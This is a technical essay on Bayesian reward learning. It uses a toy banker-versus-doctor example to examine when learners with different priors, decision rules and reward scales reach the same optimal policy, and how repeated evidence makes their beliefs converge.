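# When learners with different priors end up with the same optimal policy

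## The question and the parts of a learner

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers its goal from evidence about what people want. A programmer could instead write the goal as a scoring rule, but this is very hard to get right for complicated real-world tasks. A reward learner starts with beliefs about what the goal might be, gathers evidence, revises those beliefs and acts on them. The evidence may be an answer to a question, a person's choice between two options, or the behaviour of an expert at work.

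Two learners that do all of this in the same way but start from different beliefs may end up behaving identically, or may never do so. Even when they do, their identical behaviour can hide a difference that matters later. The outcome depends on the evidence, the world the learners act in, and what one means by "the same policy" and "the same question", which are both less clear than they look.

Two lines of research lead to this problem. The first is in artificial intelligence, where Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, what it could perceive, and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*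 (2000) gave three algorithms for this problem and found that a large set of different rewards makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has remained in the field. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) responded by assigning a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one.

The other line is preference elicitation, the study in decision theory of how to find out what somebody wants, usually by asking. In its classic question, the standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked on prenatal testing, where more than 70 outcomes matter and no patient will sit through an interview long enough to value each one. They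 treated the patient's values as random quantities, proposed taking the starting probabilities from a population of similar people, and had their program ask only the questions most likely to improve the decision. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, joined the two lines by restating the inverse problem as an elicitation problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues brought the idea to AI safety in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where a human and a robot share the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

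### From reward to learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who is deciding between banking and medicine and asks a parent for advice. In the simulated version, the child moves around a small grid with a pile of money in one square and a stethoscope in another.

A *reward function*, R, assigns each outcome or history a number for how good it is. The child has two candidate reward functions. Under the banker reward, taking the money scores 10. Under the doctor reward, taking the stethoscope scores 1. Everything else scores 0. Armstrong and colleagues also subtract 0.1 for every turn, but leaving that out makes the arithmetic simpler. The rewards are deliberately unequal, which makes it much easier to score well under the banker reward.

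A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, written as π(situation) = action. "Take the money whatever anyone says" is a policy, and so is "ask a parent, then fetch the object that goes with the answer". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

Computing an expected reward requires a model of what actions lead to, usually a *Markov decision process*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes it as (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is the set of states (for the child, squares on the grid) and A is the set of actions. The transition probabilities τ give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and μ₀ gives the chance of starting in each state. R is the reward function, and the discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.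 "Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest kind of reward learning, the learner knows everything on this list except R.

The learner's *prior*, P(R), is the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function before it has any answers. Suppose learner A assigns 0.9 to the banker reward and 0.1 to the doctor reward, while learner B assigns them 0.2 and 0.8.

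The next part is the *answer model*, P(answer | query, R), which gives the probability of each answer to a query if R is the right reward function. Statisticians call it the likelihood. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows for people's mistakes by giving each type of question a fixed rate of false yeses and false noes. Similarly, suppose the parent names the right career with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, whichever reward function is right.

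A query is anything a learner does to obtain evidence about the reward, including asking a question or setting a task for a demonstrator. The definition is broad because many kinds of human behavior can provide such evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost any human reaction to a robot as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. A comparison is a choice between two courses of action shown to the person, and a demonstration is a choice from everything the demonstrator could have done. Someone who turns a robot off has chosen "what it did so far, then nothing" over whatever it was about to do, and the robot can learn from that choice.

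*Bayes' rule* combines the prior with the answer model to give the *posterior*, P(R | answer) = P(answer | R) × P(R) / P(answer). Suppose the parent says "doctor". That answer is four times as likely under the doctor reward as under the banker reward, so both learners divide their odds on the banker reward by four. A's odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of about 0.69, and B's fall from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 0.06. The two learners "update in the same way" in the sense that the answer multiplies their odds by the same factor, but their posteriors differ because their priors did.

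Armstrong and colleagues use a broader notion, the *learning process*, which is any rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions, written P(R | history). Bayes' rule with a fixed answer model gives one learning process. A child who adopts whichever reward function a parent names follows another. The definition doesn't require the history to be evidence of anything. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", this child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

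### What "the same" can mean

Two learners could end up with the same posterior. They could have different posteriors but the same *posterior mean reward*, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their posterior probabilities. Or they could differ in both and share only the optimal policy.

Learners who agree on one item in this list also agree on the items after it. The mean reward depends only on the posterior, so learners with the same posterior have the same mean. Once the questions are over, the policy that does best in expectation is the one that is optimal for the mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir proved, so learners with the same mean have the same optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues argue similarly that if two reward functions agree at one stage of a computation, they agree on everything computed from that stage onwards. The learners must face the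 same environment with the same available actions. If several policies tie for best, "the same optimal policy" has to mean the same set of optimal policies, since even identical learners may break a tie differently.

Learners can agree on a later part, such as the mean reward, and still disagree on an earlier one, such as the posterior. If the banker and doctor rewards are the only candidates, the mean determines the posterior, because the mean payoff of the money is ten times the probability of the banker reward. This is no longer true if we add a compromise reward that pays 5 for the money and 0.5 for the stethoscope. A learner who is certain of the compromise reward has the same mean as one who is split evenly between banker and doctor, so both take the money. If they can first ask a parent who is never wrong, the certain learner gains nothing by asking, but the undecided one can raise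 its expected reward from 5 to 5.5 by asking and then fetching the right object. Equal means therefore guarantee equal policies only when the learners will get no more evidence about the reward.

The same policy can also come from different means, and learners A and B are a case of it before they ask anything:

| | Probability of the banker reward | Mean reward, money | Mean reward, stethoscope | Best action |
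|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before asking | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.10 | money |
| B, before asking | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.80 | money |
| A, after "doctor" | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.31 | money |
| B, after "doctor" | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.94 | stethoscope |

B thinks the doctor reward is four times as likely as the banker reward but still takes the money, because a one-in-five chance of 10 is worth more than a four-in-five chance of 1. The two learners therefore start with opposite opinions and the same policy. Both then hear the same answer from the same parent and apply the same rule to it, but they end up with different policies, so a single piece of evidence does not always bring learners together.

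For most purposes, the optimal policy matters most. Boutilier points out that a good decision seldom requires full knowledge of what the user wants, and Skalse and colleagues similarly note that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same result. In the last two rows of the table, however, the ambiguity does matter and the prior resolves it, so whoever chooses the prior partly determines the learner's behaviour.

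The prior can also affect how much the learner finds out. Chajewska and colleagues' program stops asking questions when the expected loss from its current recommendation, computed from its current probabilities, falls below a threshold. Before any answers, A assigns a probability of 0.1 to missing out on a reward of 1 by taking the money, so its expected loss is 0.1. For B, the expected loss is 0.8. With the threshold at 0.5, A would never consult a parent. An algorithm can also depend on a prior that its description doesn't mention. Ng and Russell's method picks a reward using heuristics and linear programming, but Ramachandran and Amir showed that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. That prior suits problems where most states have rewards close to zero.

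### When two queries are equivalent

The comparison between A and B is only fair if they ask equivalent questions, and there are at least three standards for that.

The strictest definition of equivalence, and the main one, is that two queries have the same answer probabilities under every candidate reward function. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) defines an experiment as a family of probability distributions over possible observations, one for each hypothesis. A query is an experiment in this sense, with reward functions as the hypotheses. If two queries share the same family, Bayes' rule updates any prior in the same way for both. The wording of the answers is irrelevant, so an uncle who names the *wrong* career eight times out of ten is exactly as useful as the parent, provided the learner knows this about him.

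A theorem that Blackwell proved in 1951 supports this standard. One query is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its answers, without knowing which reward is right, can reproduce the other's answers. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that this holds exactly when, for every prior, the first query spreads the possible posteriors at least as widely around that prior. If each query's answers can be reproduced from the other's in this way, both queries produce the same spread of posteriors for every learner. This equivalence depends on the list of candidate reward functions. If the list also includes one under which the child should do neither job, the parent and the uncle may no longer match.

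A weaker standard requires only that the answers be equally probable under one learner's prior. Learner A expects the parent to say "banker" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A spinner that lands on "banker" 74 per cent of the time matches that prediction but carries no information about careers. It does not match the parent under B's prior, because B expects the parent to say "banker" with probability 0.32. Matching predictions are more interesting when they cover everything an agent could do. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) studies environments that an agent could not tell apart through any sequence of actions and observations, even though their inner workings differ.

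Two queries can also be called equivalent if they provide the same amount of information, given what the learner already believes. Lindley (1956) proposed the usual measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. It builds on Shannon's information theory and is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty, in bits. For example, a bank's recruiter might always say "banker" to a child for whom the banker reward is right and flip a coin otherwise, while a hospital's recruiter always says "doctor" when the doctor reward is right and flips a coin otherwise. A child split evenly between the careers expects 0.31 bits from either conversation. The conversations still aren't interchangeable, because hearing "doctor" from the bank's recruiter proves that the doctor reward is right, while hearing it from the hospital's recruiter only makes that more likely. The tie also depends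 on the prior. Learner A expects 0.19 bits from the bank's recruiter and 0.09 from the hospital's, while B expects 0.17 and 0.27. If each chose the more informative conversation, A would talk to the bank's recruiter and B to the hospital's.

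## How beliefs about the reward become a policy

Once a learner finishes gathering evidence, it has to turn its posterior into a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that only the posterior mean reward matters at this step. The proof is short, and it also helps explain why learners A and B both take the money before they ask anything.

### Why only the mean matters

Take a fixed policy π and list the rewards of all the states in a column R. Let V be the matching column of values, where the value of a state is the discounted reward that π collects on average from that state onwards. Let T be the table of probabilities with which π leads from each state to each other state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so

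V = R + γTV, and therefore V = (I − γT)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because the discount rate γ is below 1. Each row of (I − γT)⁻¹ corresponds to one starting state s, and we call that row w(s, π). Its entries are the number of times π visits each state after starting in s, with later visits weighted less. The value of s is the sum of each state's reward times its visit count, or w(s, π) · R. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

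Now suppose the learner is unsure of R. The average of a linear formula is the formula applied to the average:

E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R].

The left side is the policy's expected value given the learner's beliefs, and the right side is its value if the posterior mean reward were the true reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policies maximise both. A Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value wherever the learner starts.

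Ramachandran and Amir measure a policy's loss by the gap, from each starting state, between what the best policy for the true reward would earn and what the learner's policy earns. They claim that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected loss whichever p-norm is used to combine these gaps into one number. Their proof works only for p = 1, which adds the gaps up. Suppose there are two starting states and two candidate rewards, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. One policy loses 1 from one of the states whichever reward is right. Another loses 1 from both states under the likelier reward and nothing under the other. The second policy has the larger expected total loss, 1.2 against 1, but its largest gap averages only 0.6, against 1 for the first. The theorem therefore holds for expected reward, but it doesn't help a designer who worries most about the worst starting state.

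Two learners can therefore share a policy even when their posteriors are very different. A learner split evenly between the banker and doctor rewards has a mean of 5 for the money and 0.5 for the stethoscope. Another learner might be split evenly between two other rewards, one giving 15 for the money and −0.5 for the stethoscope, the other giving −5 and 1.5. This second learner sees an even chance that taking the money does harm, but its means are also 5 and 0.5, so both learners take the money.

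*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to a robot that helps a person make office supplies. The person's reward puts a weight θ on each paperclip and 1 − θ on each staple, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. The person can make two items, and the robot expects two staples if θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It then acts as if it knew θ was 1/6. Given a choice between 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

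### Different means, same policy

Learners A and B have different means, but both choose the money. If p is the probability of the banker reward, the money is worth 10p on average and the stethoscope is worth 1 − p. The money is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, so p must be above 1/11, or about 0.09. A's 0.9 and B's 0.2 are both well above this. Any learner with a value of p between theirs would also choose the money, without needing to ask a question first.

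The office robot has two such thresholds. It makes 90 staples if its mean for θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Before the demonstration its mean was 1/2, so it would have made 50 of each.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy by its discounted visit counts for every pair of state and action. In a finite environment these points fill a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and every corner represents a policy that never randomises. The value of a policy is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair, so finding the best policy means finding the point of the solid furthest in the direction of the reward. At least one of the best points is always a corner.

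Each policy is optimal for a region of mean rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this region with one linear inequality for each state and action, which requires that the action be no better than the one the policy takes in that state. If two rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, and so does either reward multiplied by a positive number. The region is therefore a convex cone, a wedge that starts at zero and widens outwards. For the child, the cone for choosing the money contains every mean reward that is at least as high for the money as for the stethoscope.

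Each policy's cone is convex, so if it contains every reward function that two learners still consider possible, it also contains both of their means. The policy is then optimal for both learners, whatever probabilities they assign. This condition fails for A and B because the doctor reward lies outside the money's cone. They agree only because the banker reward is large enough to bring both of their means inside it.

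At the boundary of a cone, a tiny difference in belief can reverse the policy. A learner with p = 0.092 takes the money, while one with p = 0.090 takes the stethoscope. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler case, in which the reward is c times the agent's position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative, so the optimal policy depends only on the sign of c.

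In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) set out to explain why reinforcement learning makes language models brittle, and proved that this jump is general. If two reward functions differ by at most ε anywhere, the values of their best actions differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Values therefore change smoothly with the reward, but the best action can change abruptly. Wherever a finite number of actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump, because the policy switches to a single action as soon as the tie breaks.

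Two learners just on either side of a boundary choose differently, though each expects the other's choice to be almost as good as its own. At p = 0.090, for example, the stethoscope's expected reward is only 0.01 higher than the money's. But if the banker reward is correct, the learner that takes the money gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

Xu also proved that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. With a bonus of standard size (a weight of 1), the learners at 0.092 and 0.090, which are near the boundary, would both take the money about half the time, so their policies become more similar. But A and B, which had exactly the same policy without the bonus, would take the money with probabilities 0.9999 and 0.77, because each learner's policy now depends on how far its mean is from the boundary.

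### The scale of each candidate reward

Suppose someone multiplies the banker reward by 0.05, so that taking the money earns 0.5 instead of 10. A learner who is certain of the banker reward still takes the money, since 0.5 is better than nothing. For an uncertain learner, the money is now better only if 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, which raises the threshold from 1/11 to 2/3. A, at 0.9, still takes the money, but B, at 0.2, now takes the stethoscope, although neither has changed its mind about which reward is right.

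Multiplying the whole mean reward by 0.05 would have changed nothing, because the mean would have stayed in the same cone. Multiplying only one candidate changes the balance between the candidates, and so changes the mean's direction. If the money pays k, the child should take it when the probability of the banker reward is greater than 1/(1 + k), or equivalently when k times the odds on the banker reward is greater than 1. The decision depends only on this product, so cutting the payoff to a twentieth has the same effect as cutting the odds to a twentieth.

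Once learning is over, a probability works like a weight. A learner that gives R₁ and R₂ a 50 per cent chance each of being right follows the same policy as one that treats both as right and equally important. We therefore can't predict much about behaviour from a prior until we know the scale of each candidate reward. Two learners can have identical probabilities and act differently because their designers chose different units. This is easy to overlook because a demonstrator who always acts optimally would behave the same way under either scale.

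One remedy is to rescale the candidate rewards so that they are comparable. *MORAL* (2022) describes a method that combines several learned reward functions using weights inferred from people's preferences. The method divides each reward function by the total reward that its own learned policy earns. This protects the learning, because in the method's model of how people answer, a reward on a very large scale could let a single answer rule out much of the posterior. In the child's case, the same division would make the money worth 1 under the banker reward and the stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor reward. The threshold would then be 1/2, and A and B would disagree.

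That may be a reasonable choice, but it assumes that becoming a banker when banking is right is exactly as good as becoming a doctor when medicine is right. Someone has to decide how much success under one candidate is worth compared with success under another, and whether A and B agree depends on that decision as much as on their priors.

### The decision rule is part of the learner

So far both learners have maximised expected reward. Many methods instead pick the most probable reward function, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, and act as if it were true. Under this rule A still takes the money, but B takes the stethoscope, because it gives the doctor reward a probability of 0.8. By its own beliefs B then expects a reward of 0.8, when it could have expected 2. Two learners with the same prior and answer model can therefore end up with different policies if their decision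 rules differ, so "learning in the same way" has to include the decision rule.

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning use the most-probable-reward rule implicitly. Choi and Kim showed that five earlier methods, most of them not presented as Bayesian, are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under some prior and some measure of fit to the data. They also argued that this rule is better than using the mean reward, because the mean averages over infinitely many reward functions that conflict with what the expert did.

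Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the leftmost state. The leftmost state pays 0.1, the rightmost pays 1, and the optimal policy is to try to move right everywhere. The learner sees the expert do this in every state. It knows that the three middle states pay nothing, so it only has to estimate the two end rewards. If it plans with the posterior mean, it chooses the returning action in the leftmost state, even though the prior is centred on the true rewards and the expert tried to move right there. If it plans with the most probable reward, it finds the correct policy.

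This objection depends on the learner's answer model allowing for mistakes, although this expert made none. If the learner assumed that the expert never errs, every reward left in its posterior would lie in the cone of the expert's policy, and so would the posterior mean, because the cone is convex. The example is thus evidence of a poor match between the answer model and the expert. It does not contradict the theorem, because a rule that is best on average over the posterior can still do worse than another rule in a particular case.

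Choi and Kim's experiments suggest that the problem has practical consequences. They compared the two rules in grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares, using the same prior and the same answer model. The most probable reward gave a better policy than the mean in seven of eight comparisons. Part of the gap may come from computation, since the program for the mean had to estimate it by random sampling and produced no result for the largest problems.

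A weakness of the most-probable-reward rule is that it depends on how the designer divides up the candidates. Suppose B's designer replaces the doctor reward with five almost identical versions, each with probability 0.16. The banker reward, at 0.2, is now the most probable single candidate, so B switches to the money even though its beliefs about careers haven't changed. The mean would hardly change. With a fixed list of candidates, however, the most-probable-reward rule avoids the scale problem because it never compares payoffs across candidates.

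A third group of rules guards against bad outcomes. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) score a policy by a mixture of its expected reward and its conditional value at risk, which is its average reward across the worst cases in the posterior, such as the worst 5 per cent. With all the weight on expected reward, their method reduces to the mean rule. They tested it on a problem in which a factory's machines wear out in four stages, and neglect does little harm on average but occasionally does a lot. The mean rule never replaces any parts. With all the weight on conditional value at risk, the method always replaces them at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before.

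In the child example, both learners give each candidate reward a probability above 5 per cent, so full caution about the worst 5 per cent makes each learner try to do as well as possible under whichever reward is worse for its policy. The best policy is to take the money with probability 1/11 and the stethoscope otherwise, which earns an average of 10/11 under either reward. A and B therefore agree again, this time because the difference between their priors does not affect the rule's result. A gives up the expected reward of 9 it would get by always taking the money. The agreement also depends on the 5 per cent cutoff, because with a 15 per cent cutoff A would go back to taking the money every time and B would not.

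| Decision rule | A, money pays 10 | B, money pays 10 | A, money pays 0.5 | B, money pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | money | money | money | stethoscope |
| Most probable reward | money | stethoscope | money | stethoscope |
| Worst 5 per cent | money with probability 1/11 | money with probability 1/11 | money with probability 2/3 | money with probability 2/3 |

Unlike the mean rule, cautious rules also depend on where each reward function puts its zero. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a robot treats the reward its programmer wrote only as evidence of what the programmer meant, and then plans for the worst case. If we add 9 to every outcome under the doctor reward, the money gives a reward of 9 and the stethoscope 10. The stethoscope is still better by 1, so the mean rule's threshold stays at 1/11, but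 the worst-case rule now takes the money with probability 10/11 instead of 1/11. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a cautious learner needs a reference point for comparing rewards. They tried several and got the best results by measuring each plan against the behaviour that the programmer's reward had produced in training, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

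How much the choice of rule matters depends on the problem. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) derived a mean-reward policy and a cautious policy from the same posterior in each of 100 random grids. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy under the true reward. Averaged over the posterior, the mean-reward policy scored 112 and the cautious one 108. Scores can exceed 100 here because some rewards in the posterior assign higher values than the true one. In the worst tenth of the posterior, the two policies scored 60 and 62, and under the true reward they scored 75.4 and 75.8. In these grids, two learners with the same posterior but different attitudes to risk would have followed different policies but done about equally well.

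### While questions remain

The theorem doesn't cover a learner that can still ask questions, because its proof requires a policy's visit counts to be the same whichever reward is right. For example, a child might follow the policy "ask a parent, then fetch the object that goes with the answer". If the parent is right eight times out of ten, the child reaches the money with probability 0.8 under the banker reward and 0.2 under the doctor reward. Because the visit counts vary with the reward, the average of reward times visit count no longer equals the average reward times the average visit count.

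B should ask before choosing. Treating each reward function separately gives asking an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.24, which is more than the 2 that B expects from taking the money at once. The mistake would lead B to take the money at once, because it undervalues asking. If B asks, it expects to reach the money with probability 0.32 and the stethoscope with probability 0.68, and multiplying these by the mean rewards of 2 and 0.8 gives only about 1.18. A gains nothing by asking, since it would take the money after either answer.

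*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly restricts the theorem to a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and observes nothing more about the reward. For the whole interaction, including the learning phase, it proves only that the best joint behaviour can depend on the current state and the robot's full belief. The restriction also excludes a learner that can see how much reward it is collecting, because each reward gives it more evidence.

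## How repeated answers outweigh a prior

After one "doctor" answer, learners A and B had different policies. Now suppose the child can ask as many relatives, teachers and neighbours as it likes. Each names the right career with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent. (Ten answers from one parent would not be independent, because the parent would probably make the same mistake each time.) A and B hear the same answers, and their answer model is correct. The reward is *identifiable*, which means that unlimited answers of this kind would be enough to determine which reward function is right.

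### Counting the answers

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply repeatedly in odds form. The odds on the banker reward are its probability divided by the probability of the doctor reward, and each answer changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | banker) / P(answer | doctor).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. It is 1/4 for a "doctor" answer, as before, and 4 for a "banker" answer, so one answer of each kind cancel out. Only the surplus n matters, which is the number of "doctor" answers minus the number of "banker" answers:

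odds = prior odds / 4ⁿ.

The money is the better choice as long as the odds are above 1/10, which is the same threshold as a probability of 1/11.

| Surplus of "doctor" answers | A's odds | A's probability | B's odds | B's probability | A takes | B takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | money | money |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.063 | 0.059 | money | stethoscope |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0.015 | money | stethoscope |
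| 3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | money | stethoscope |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | stethoscope | stethoscope |

B switches at a surplus of one and A at a surplus of four, so they disagree when the surplus is between one and three and agree once it reaches four. If the doctor reward is right, each answer raises the surplus by 1 with probability 0.8 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.6. On average, the surplus therefore first reaches one after about 1.7 answers (1/0.6) and four after about 6.7 (4/0.6).

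These first switches may not be final. From any level, the surplus has a 0.2/0.8 chance of ever dropping one lower, so A has a one-in-four chance of going back to the money at some point. The chance that the two learners would choose differently is 9 per cent after ten answers and below 1 per cent after twenty. If the banker reward is right, they usually agree throughout, since B has a 1/4 chance of ever switching and A has a 1/256 chance.

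A's odds start out 36 times as high as B's and stay that way, because every answer multiplies both by the same factor. The learners' probabilities still converge, because a 36-fold difference in odds makes a large difference to probabilities in the middle of the range but very little near 0 or 1. A always needs about 2.6 more answers than B to reach the same probability (4 to the power 2.6 is roughly 36).

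The gap in probability can widen before it closes. Two learners who start at 0.99 and 0.73 also have odds in the ratio 36, and two "doctor" answers move them apart, to 0.86 and 0.15. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on how observers with different priors come to agree, gives a case where the gap widens on average. With five possible outcomes, a first observation raises the expected distance between two observers from 0.20 to 0.23, and a second removes it.

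### Converging on the true reward

Joseph Doob proved a general theorem about this in *Application of the Theory of Martingales* (1949). *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009) describes the original version, in which an unknown number has a prior density and each possible value gives the observations a different distribution. The posterior mean then converges to the true value and the posterior variance goes to zero.

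*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) proves a more general version. For a reward learner, it assumes that the true reward is drawn at random from the learner's prior, that the answers are independent and follow the answer model, and that no two rewards give the same answer probabilities. With probability 1, the posterior then concentrates in any neighbourhood of the true reward, however small. The posterior mean of any quantity that depends on the reward also converges to the quantity's true value, provided the prior mean is finite.

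Applying this last result to the payoff of each outcome shows that the posterior mean reward converges to the true reward. If one policy is strictly best under the true reward, the mean enters that policy's cone after finitely many answers and stays there. Two learners who meet the premises therefore end up with the same optimal policy, even if they question different people. If several policies tie for best under the true reward, the learners may keep switching between them.

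The proof has two main steps. First, a learner's current probability is always the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next answer. For example, B starts at 0.2. It expects "banker" with probability 0.32, which would raise it to 0.5, and "doctor" with probability 0.68, which would lower it to 0.059, and the average of these is 0.2. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, and Doob had already shown that martingales of this kind converge. Second, the share of "doctor" answers tends to 0.8 under one reward and 0.2 under the other, so an endless record of answers would reveal the reward, and the learner's probability must therefore converge to certainty about the truth.

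The guarantee's weak point is that it holds "with probability 1" under the learner's own prior. If the prior covers a finite list of rewards and gives each a positive probability, the guarantee holds for every reward on the list. With a continuous range of rewards, it may fail for some rewards that together have prior probability zero. Critics pointed out that the theorem applies even to a prior with all its weight on one point, where it guarantees nothing about any other. Miller replies that a sensible prior avoids this. If finitely many numbers describe the reward and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume.

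We still can't tell whether a particular reward is one of the exceptions, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) emphasises. Schwartz removed this drawback in 1965 by making stronger assumptions. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, Schwartz's theorem covers every possible truth, provided that the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose predictions are close to the true ones, and that statistical tests can separate the truth from distant alternatives. Covering every truth matters most when describing the reward takes infinitely many numbers, because the exceptions can then be numerous even under a prior that looks reasonable.

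### Converging on each other

Blackwell and Dubins's *Merging of opinions with increasing information* (1962) compares two learners with each other, rather than with the truth as Doob's theorem does. A prior over rewards and an answer model together assign a probability to every event in the endless series of answers, such as "more than half the answers will be 'doctor' in the long run". Its theorem requires that whenever learner 1 gives an event probability zero, learner 2 does too. Learner 2 is then certain that their predictions will merge. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* sets out, this means that the largest difference between the two learners' probabilities, across all future events, goes to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both learners are certain that their predictions will merge.

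When the list of rewards is finite, the condition holds in both directions if the learners give positive probability to the same rewards, as A and B do. Since an endless series of answers would reveal the reward, the largest difference between their predictions equals the difference between their probabilities for the banker reward. This difference falls from 0.70 at the start to 0.03 at a surplus of four.

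QuantEcon proves the theorem by following the ratio of the probabilities that the two learners gave to the answers so far. This ratio converges to a positive, finite limit. For A and B, the limit is 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 if the doctor reward is right and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if the banker reward is right. Each new answer multiplies the ratio by A's predictive probability for that answer divided by B's, so as the ratio converges, the two learners' predictions must become almost the same.

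This theorem, unlike Doob's, requires neither independent answers nor an identifiable reward, but the learners must see the same answers. It is also about predictions, so if two rewards are indistinguishable, the learners can come to agree on every future answer without ever agreeing on the reward.

### When a prior rules out the truth

Even a very opinionated learner can come to agree with others, given enough common data, although Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the result as applying to rational agents who are "not too opinionated". At prior odds of a million to one on the banker reward, the child switches to the stethoscope at a surplus of twelve, which takes 20 answers on average if the doctor reward is right.

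Repeated answers cannot outweigh a prior of exactly zero. If learner C is certain of the banker reward, its probability for the doctor reward is zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio leaves it at zero. QuantEcon gives the example of two people watching a coin, one certain that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the other certain that it does so 75 per cent of the time. However many flips they see, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differ by 45 percentage points. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on zero probabilities is sufficient for merging and essentially necessary.

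For B and C, the condition holds in only one direction, because B allows for everything that C considers possible but C rules out something that B does not. C is therefore certain that B will come to agree with it. B gives this a probability of 0.2 and permanent disagreement a probability of 0.8. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) therefore treats the theorem as a statement about what a forecaster *believes* will happen to the two sets of forecasts.

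A learner that rules out the true reward can still end up with the right policy. If the compromise reward is the true one, assigning 5 to the money and 0.5 to the stethoscope, taking the money is still the best choice for C, even though C is wrong about the reward.

### How fast the learners converge

The speed depends on how differently the competing rewards predict the answers. The usual measure is *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true reward:

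D = Σ P(answer | true reward) × log₂ [P(answer | true reward) / P(answer | rival)].

When people are right 80 per cent of the time, D = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits per answer, so a typical answer divides the odds on the wrong reward by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. A learner needs roughly log₂(prior odds / threshold odds) / D answers. For A this gives log₂(90) / 1.2, or about 5.4. The exact figure of 6.7 is higher because the surplus moves in whole steps.

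| How often people are right | Relative entropy, bits per answer | Average wait until B first switches | Average wait until A first switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.12 | 15 answers | 60 answers |
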